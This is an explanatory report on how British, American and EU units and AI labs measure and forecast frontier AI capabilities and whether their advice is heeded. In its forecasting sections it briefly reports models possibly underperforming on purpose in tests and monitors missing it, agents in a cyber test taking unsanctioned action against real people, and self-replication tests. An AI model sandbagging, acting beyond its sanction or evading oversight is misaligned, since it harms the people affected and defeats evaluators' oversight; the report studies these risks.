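# Government and laboratory units that track frontier AI capabilities: how they are organised and whether their advice is heeded

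## What does a unit that tracks AI capabilities do, and when has its advice been heeded?

A tracking unit is a standing team in a government or an AI company that measures or forecasts what the most advanced AI systems can do and reports to the people who make decisions about them. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenAI's Preparedness team. These units mostly advise. The formal power to approve, delay or stop an action, called a decision right, usually belongs to someone else, such as a minister or a chief executive.

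These units track frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes, and adds that AI's full potential is still unclear. Frontier models therefore need testing, because the developer of a general-purpose model, unlike the maker of a pocket calculator, learns much of what it can do only after building it.

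All three units date from 2023. The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce that April, with an initial £100 million. In November it made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI (UK government, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023), and in February 2025 the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. The US Commerce Department's centre also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and by late 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) set out the duties of the company's Preparedness team.

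### Evaluating, forecasting and warning

The framework gave the team three jobs that people often confuse. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do now. A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement of what later models will be able to do. A warning is either of these delivered to somebody who can act on it while action can still help. OpenAI also asked the team to send a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board.

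An episode from late 2026 shows that a unit can measure a capability clearly without having foreseen it, and that the public warning may come from another body. UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's staff had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued the public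 warning, and its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

Trend lines make it harder to separate evaluation from forecasting. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that in UK AISI tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Extending this past trend for another year gives tasks about five times as long, but that forecast assumes the rate holds, and Narayan added that the most recent models had substantially exceeded it.

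Most existing units mainly evaluate AI systems. The AI Security Institute lists testing leading systems before release as its first task, followed by informing policymakers and researching solutions. Its founding paper named three core functions (evaluation, safety research and information exchange) and treated early warning as something better evaluations would provide. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and described its work mainly as evaluation. OpenAI's framework names forecasting as one of its team's duties, but this is not evidence of how well the team has done it.

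The imbalance matters because of lead time, the time between a warning and the point at which it is too late to act. If a company needs six months to secure a dangerous model against theft, and its unit detects the danger on the day training ends, the company will hold a poorly protected model for six months unless it started the work earlier because of a forecast. OpenAI's framework allowed for this by applying its security rule when the company reached "high" risk or when its staff forecast that it would. For some dangers, even a test may come too late. In November 2026 UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. Signs of the process may appear only once it has begun, according to an account of the letter in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

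### From measurement to action

Advice can fail at any of the six points between a test and its effect on the world: measurement, judgement, report, recipient, decision and action.

The British government's founding paper acknowledged that evaluators may underestimate a model because a poor test can miss some of its abilities. To counter this, OpenAI planned to test versions of its models tuned for misuse, and developers often give CAISI models with fewer safeguards or none. Testers also need access to the models. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the MPs' findings, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, records that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access and that UK AISI depends on voluntary cooperation.

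A unit has to judge how much danger a test score implies, and it can overestimate or underestimate that danger. The models that beat Zero Energy had their cyber safeguards disabled, and Haigh cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, so two competent readers could give quite different advice based on the same result.

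The unit must then write up its findings and share them. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, though it went on evaluating models internally. This left the findings available to officials but not to the public or outside researchers. Companies can also limit what a report reveals. In a parliamentary exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) told the prime minister that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence.

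A finished report may still go to the wrong officials, or reach the right ones too slowly. This was the official rationale in October 2026 for a plan to move three senior CAISSI staff to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

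The person making the decision may have good grounds to reject a unit's advice. The unit's expertise covers what a model can do, but a decision about release also involves money, national competition and the benefits that users would forgo. The MPs said that UK AISI should supply technical evidence and that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide what risks society accepts. The chain therefore breaks down when nobody carries out a decision, but not when the person in charge rejects advice for good reasons. Haigh conceded that organisations had heard all of his recommendations before the Zero Energy test, and his complaint was about urgency.

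### Six fates of advice

Advice counts as heeded if it changed a decision, or if someone with the authority to decide replied to it with reasons. The possible outcomes under this definition are as follows.

| Fate | What the decision-maker does | Heeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Does what the unit advised | Yes |
| Partly adopted | Takes some of the advice, or a weaker version | Yes, as to the part that changed the decision |
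| Delayed | Acts later than the unit advised | Yes, if it still changes a decision |
| Rejected with reasons | Declines, and explains why | Yes |
| Ignored | Receives the advice and neither acts nor answers | No |
| Never requested | Decides without asking the unit | No |

A reasoned rejection counts as heeding because forecasts are sometimes wrong and leaders answer for more than one risk, so a unit can fairly expect a hearing but not obedience. But reasons are easy to give, and a chief executive who answered every memo courteously and never changed a plan would have a perfect score. Rejections therefore need a separate count from adoptions.

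Delay can also make advice look more effective than it was. If a unit advises securing a model before release and the developer does so a month after release, the advice looks like a success in an annual review but may have come too late to achieve anything. Decisions made without consulting the unit are the hardest to find because the unit wrote no memo about them.

### Four tests of influence

A unit's supporters and critics both have reasons to misjudge its influence, so a claim that its advice was heeded should pass four tests. The advice must have come before the decision. The decision-maker should cite it, preferably in a document not written for the public. The decision must be one that would have been different without the advice. Following the advice should also have required giving up money, time or political standing, because people readily take advice to do what they already wanted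 to do. The third test is the most important and the hardest to pass, since nobody can observe what would have been decided without the advice.

In an invented case, a company plans to release a model on 1 April. On 1 March its tracking unit reports that the model can help a novice break into corporate networks, and advises a three-month delay while engineers build safeguards. The company releases the model on 13 May, six weeks late, with some of the safeguards in place, and the chief executive's announcement attributes the delay to "additional safety work". Internal papers list two further causes: a server shortage, which engineers had reported in February and which by itself would have held the release until 29 April, and a fault in the billing software.

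The company arguably adopted part of the unit's advice. It built some safeguards that it might otherwise have skipped, and it waited perhaps two of the thirteen weeks that the unit had asked for. The release slipped by six weeks after the memo, but the unit did not cause the whole delay, because a server shortage reported before the memo explains four of those weeks. The memo may account for the other two, unless the billing fault would also have taken until 13 May to fix, in which case the memo did not change the date at all. The chief executive cited safety, but this is weak evidence, since a company would rather announce a delay for safety than one for a shortage of servers. The company gave up at most two weeks of sales, because it could not have served its customers during the first four.

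UK AISI's advice to Prime Minister Andy Burnham is an unusually clear case of advice being heeded, because it came before he acted and he cited it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors briefed him on 29 November 2026 on the danger that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight, while stressing that they remained highly uncertain. The next day he quoted them to a committee of MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four guardrails.

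The remaining tests are harder to judge. Burnham told the MPs that his intervention also came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and he pointed to a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks that month. Days earlier, an attack had disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, so the letter may have changed the timing and tone of his intervention more than its direction. The day's announcements also imposed little on companies, which were asked to be transparent but not required to delay any model.

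### Why the public record is skewed

A count of cases from published material relies on a biased sample, because much of the advice is secret. Some of it is secret for sound reasons. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. The justification for other secrecy is less obvious. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reported that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Secrecy hides both the warnings officials followed and those they dropped, so it does not by itself skew the count in one direction.

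The public record is skewed towards cases where companies heeded advice, because they have good reason to announce restraint and no similar reason to publicise a warning they overrode. After the Zero Energy result became public, for example, OpenAI said that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had and required extra review for wider access, which may well be true.

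Leaks and testimony from former staff bias the evidence the other way, because an employee whose warning changed a release plan has little reason to resign or call a reporter. The account of CAISI's silencing rests on unnamed people, some of whom were describing a struggle for control between officials. América TeVé's account of the centre's later ties to the White House rests on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. In Britain, the inquiry announced in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) began with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Their testimony is valuable, especially because the MPs heard that contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from speaking.

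Even a published document can mislead about what is typical. The UK AISI letter is unusually good evidence because it has a date, named signatories and a recipient who answered in public within a day. But it is public because Burnham, on the day he was acting on it, asked the institute to publish it.

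## How do these units forecast capabilities, and how accurate have they been?

Most capability forecasts that outsiders can check come from non-profits, not from the tracking units. Forecasters use four methods: they extend a measured trend, ask experts for probabilities, write scenarios, or build tests that a model should pass shortly before it becomes dangerous. Most forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026 underestimated progress, though *AI 2027* overestimated it for the scenario's first year.

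### Extending a measured trend

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method that UK AISI later adopted. It rests on the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR sets out the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff pay professionals to attempt software tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They run each model six times on every task and fit a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. They then plot the horizons of successive models against release dates and fit an exponential trend, which a forecaster can extend:

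H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

Here H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead and D is the doubling time in months. If the best model has a horizon of one hour today and D is 4, the horizon doubles three times in twelve months and reaches 8 hours. If D is 7, it doubles about 1.7 times and reaches about 3.3 hours. After two years, the horizon is 64 hours if D is 4 and about 11 hours if D is 7.

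The formula also gives dates, since reaching a horizon H takes D × log2(H/H0) months. A month of human work is about 160 hours. Reaching that horizon from one hour takes 7.3 doublings, or 29 months if D is 4 and 51 months if D is 7.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the doubling time had been about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) forecast that if the six-year trend continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own.

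Later models allow a rough check. METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The seven-month trend implied 3.3 hours, which is below the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR had also tentatively suggested, from only six data points, that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. That faster trend implied between 5 and 16 hours, a range that includes the estimate for Opus 4.6.

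The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the period chosen. In January 2026, METR calculated it as 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Individual measurements are also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
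| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide partly because METR had few tasks that were too hard for it. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November METR published longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

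The gain in ability behind a tenfold increase in time horizon depends on where the increase starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may account for some of the growth between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, but it does not account for the later rise from one hour to twelve.

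### The British cyber trend

UK AISI applied the same method to hacking tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, which it called an upper bound. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 staff estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. If the horizon starts at one hour, the revision raises the horizon expected a year later from 2.8 hours to 5.9. Part of the revision may come from the later starting date.

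The February estimate used an 80% success rate. Removing any one model from the data kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single past model determined the result, but this check could not show how the next two models would perform. The longest estimates also relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. UK AISI cautioned that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

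The measured trend depends on how much computing testers allow. UK AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it could compare models over time. Its *More compute, more capability* raised the cap to 50 million. The horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra computing. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

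Other teams found similar rates. UK AISI calculated from METR's data that horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested hacking tasks with ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These results support a doubling time of less than a year, but leave a wide range for any particular forecast.

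A narrower forecast proved too low within months. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the 50% horizon for tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

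### Asking experts and trained forecasters

A survey can cover questions for which nobody has a trend line. The organisers write a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, then ask each member of a panel for a probability. They often let members read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, then take the median. After the deadline, they can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

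In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a large forecasting exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its panels included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025, which gives the two forecasts Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

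A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But the panels also underestimated progress on three academic benchmarks. Superforecasters gave the results that models reached by mid-2025 probabilities of 7% to 20%, and experts gave them 21% to 44%. All four questions depended on the general pace of AI progress, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. The experts were closer on each question, but they also tended to underestimate progress.

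Governments draw on such work. According to the law firm Trowers, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with input from more than 100 specialists, used research by the institute and the OECD for its scenarios and forecasts. UK AISI has funded interviews with AI researchers about their differing predictions for the automation of AI research. It has also published findings from interviews about the obstacles to AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Such interviews can show why experts disagree, but nobody can score the predictions without probabilities and deadlines.

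### Writing scenarios and running exercises

A scenario is a story, with dates, about how events could unfold. Its writers choose the developments that matter most, work out how each would affect the others and include numbers that readers can later check. In an exercise, officials or company staff play their own roles in such a story and make decisions as it develops. An exercise can reveal an unclear legal power or a missing contact even if its premise never comes true, so its value depends less on accuracy than that of a published timeline.

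In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The project later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the forecast pace.

Two of the gaps were visible during 2025. In the scenario, models scored 85% by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the best actual score was about 75%. Another commenter pointed out that one of the project's curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, had a horizon of about 66 minutes, and the top of its uncertainty range was a little over two hours.

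The comparison looked different by late 2026. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read this as several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s timeline. He added that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

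These figures measure slightly different things. METR attributed most, but not all, of Anthropic's faster progress to AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Still, *AI 2027* overestimated progress on software tests in 2025 and, on Mowshowitz's reading, underestimated research speed a year later. This suggests that forecasters cannot correct for past errors by adding or subtracting a fixed delay.

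### Setting an alarm below the threshold

Early-warning tests let a unit prepare for a capability without predicting when it will arrive. The unit first defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which specified safeguards are required. It then identifies skills a model would need before reaching that level and builds easier tests of those skills. Finally, it chooses a score that will trigger preparations and repeats the tests as models improve.

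A company can use the trend formula to decide how far below the threshold to set its alarm. If its safeguards are due at a horizon of 16 hours and the alarm is set at 2 hours, the horizon has to double three times between them. That gives the company 21 months of notice if the doubling time, D, is 7 months, but only 12 if D is 4. Infrequent testing shortens the notice further, because a model may pass the alarm level between tests.

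UK AISI's tests of self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto other computers, suit this purpose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 simplified tasks. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. A unit watching for self-replication would therefore give most weight to those later steps.

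Capability tests fail as a warning if testers do not draw out a model's full ability. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. It found that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have given false reassurance. Models might also underperform on purpose. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about doing so. However, it had confirmed that models can underperform subtly when told to, and it warned that its monitors might miss unprompted cases.

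An early warning is also of little use if the threshold is so vague that specialists have to debate afterwards whether a model has passed it. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the evidence, the company appeared to have crossed it already.

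### Which units publish forecasts

UK AISI publishes trends but declines to call them forecasts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a human an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, success rose from under 9% to 50%. Models also overtook specialists with doctorates on UK AISI's biology and chemistry questions. Safeguards improved unevenly. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and over seven hours to break those of another released six months later, but they broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

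UK AISI warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast" and that it might underestimate what models could do. The institute also promised regular editions, but its list of publications showed no second one by mid-November 2026. Nearly everything else on the list was an evaluation, a testing method or news about the organisation. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) nevertheless states that the findings will inform policy decisions.

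CAISI's published work was also mainly evaluation. OpenAI's framework requires internal forecasts, but the date the company has given publicly, March 2028 for an AI system able to do research, is a target. A company may miss a target because it changed its plans, so the result is weak evidence of its skill at forecasting.

Anthropic showed METR its predictions for future models' scores, according to METR's report as reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, but the company had the right to redact anything not already public. Its published safety documents give estimates of the present, not forecasts. For example, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put the current acceleration of Anthropic's progress at 1.5 times or more, Mowshowitz reports. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the company's past predictions with what happened, although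 Anthropic's staff can.

### Do benchmark trends say anything about harm?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts mislead because they measure tidy tasks that a computer can mark automatically, while real work is messier. He compares the charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied.

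METR accepts much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires who lack context, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks. In its November 2026 update, METR tested judgement directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 12-hour horizon is therefore poor evidence that AI can replace a skilled employee for 12 hours.

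It is better evidence about hacking, where success is easy to verify and failure may do the attacker little harm. An employer needs a system that works nearly every time, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. Retrying therefore helps with some targets but not others.

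Evidence closer to real harm shows that some dangerous abilities carry over from tests to practice. UK AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes novices succeeding at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These findings do not give the probability of a serious attack, which also depends on motives and defences.

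### Forecasts firm enough to support a decision

The measured trends are reliable enough for planning six to twelve months ahead if the planner uses a range of doubling times. Starting from a one-hour horizon, a doubling time of seven months gives about 3 hours after a year, and a doubling time of three months gives 16. A security team can prepare for the higher figure, and a unit can start building harder tests before the current ones become too easy. A law that takes effect when models reach a 10-hour horizon would be safer than one that takes effect in the month they are forecast to reach it.

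Governments also have useful evidence for forecasting how soon a capability will spread. UK AISI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the leading closed models at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in the institute's later tests. Once a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability, a government can reasonably plan for an open-weight model to match it within a year, though the gap may keep narrowing.

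Panel forecasts can support a decision that does not depend on their exact value. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a £200 million loss. It is worth paying for if the chance of the loss exceeds 5%. If a panel puts that chance at 30%, the precaution is justified even if the true chance is half that. But if superforecasters say 2.3% and experts say 8.6%, as they did on the mathematics question, the decision depends on which group the minister believes, and neither has a good enough record on AI to justify choosing it over the other.

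Long-range forecasts, such as the year in which AI will run its own research, are too uncertain to justify a costly and irreversible step on their own, but they can justify cheaper preparations, including tests that would show early on whether the forecast is coming true.

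## Where do governments place these units, and what powers do they have?

Britain's tracking unit is in its science department and the United States' is in its commerce department. Neither unit can make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The European Union gave this work to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which also enforces the law that applies to frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines.

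| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Government decision; no statute set out its duties in July 2026 | Commission decision of 2024 and the EU AI Act |
| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026) | About $15 million (2026) | Part of the Commission's budget |
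| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | More than 125 (2025) |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Legal power to demand documents and test models |
| Who receives the advice | Ministers, the prime minister, other agencies | Commerce Department, other agencies | The Commission, which also enforces the rules |
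| Publishing | Publishes research and trends | Officials reportedly halted its assessments in June 2026 | Must publish its scientific panel's opinions, except for secrets |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

The staff figures aren't directly comparable, because UK AISI's covers only technical staff, while the AI Office's includes people who promote the use of AI in industry. The American budget is also less secure than it looks, because part of it is a loan. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying out over two years. UK AISI's budget is almost six times as large.

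### Britain's research institute

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the science ministry. It tests models and funds outside research, but does not license models or write rules. Companies voluntarily let it test their models before release. It says that its partnerships give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, and that it uses this access to support their safety decisions. It also has priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These are useful for experiments on open-weight models, which it can run without a developer's help.

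The institute's influence depends more on its people than on law. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser and had previously led OpenAI's governance team. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed the institute's letter to the prime minister as its directors.

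Because Leung holds both jobs, a finding can reach the prime minister without first passing through the science ministry. But this is a personal arrangement, and a new prime minister could quickly end it. Her roles may also conflict, since she has to report what the tests found as an officer of the institute but may have to weigh those findings against economic growth or relations with Washington as an adviser.

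The institute can also work through agencies that have more authority or a wider audience. Transformer reports that the institute contributes to regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which issued the public warning after the Zero Energy test.

### America's testing centre

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its latest name refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. He adopted it in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

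According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. They also check foreign systems for backdoors. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in the federal government and has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so its staff represent the interests of companies whose products they test.

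No law requires anyone in the federal government or at AI companies to listen to CAISI, as Transformer points out. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would write its duties into law and raise its budget.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, although a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head as well. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but NIST's page for the centre listed no head on 24 November.

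CAISI's freedom to publish depends on the administration. On 26 June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about a reported order to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). NIST still lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt may have had exceptions or taken time to apply.

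NIST, a standards agency, needs outside help with some of the most dangerous subjects. For example, few of its staff could judge whether a model's answer about nuclear bomb design is useful, but a nuclear weapons laboratory can. In November 2024 the Commerce Department therefore set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, chaired by the centre. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce pooled expertise but gave the centre no power over companies. According to NIST's current page, the centre coordinates with the three departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The page does not mention TRAINS, so it is unclear whether the group still meets under that name.

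### The EU's regulator

The AI Office supervises companies that provide what the AI Act calls "general-purpose AI models". Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models to this group.

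The Office's tracking work gets less attention than its enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at a meeting on 16 November. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight.

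The Commission can go through three stages when it investigates a model:

1. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can send the provider a request for information. The request has to state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model if the documents do not settle the matter, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do this.
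3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt a business more than a single fine.

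These powers mostly apply after a company has released a model. The Act does not require the company to get the Commission's approval first, but the Commission can take a dangerous model off the market.

The Office sent its first information requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its new powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security and independent testing. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk.

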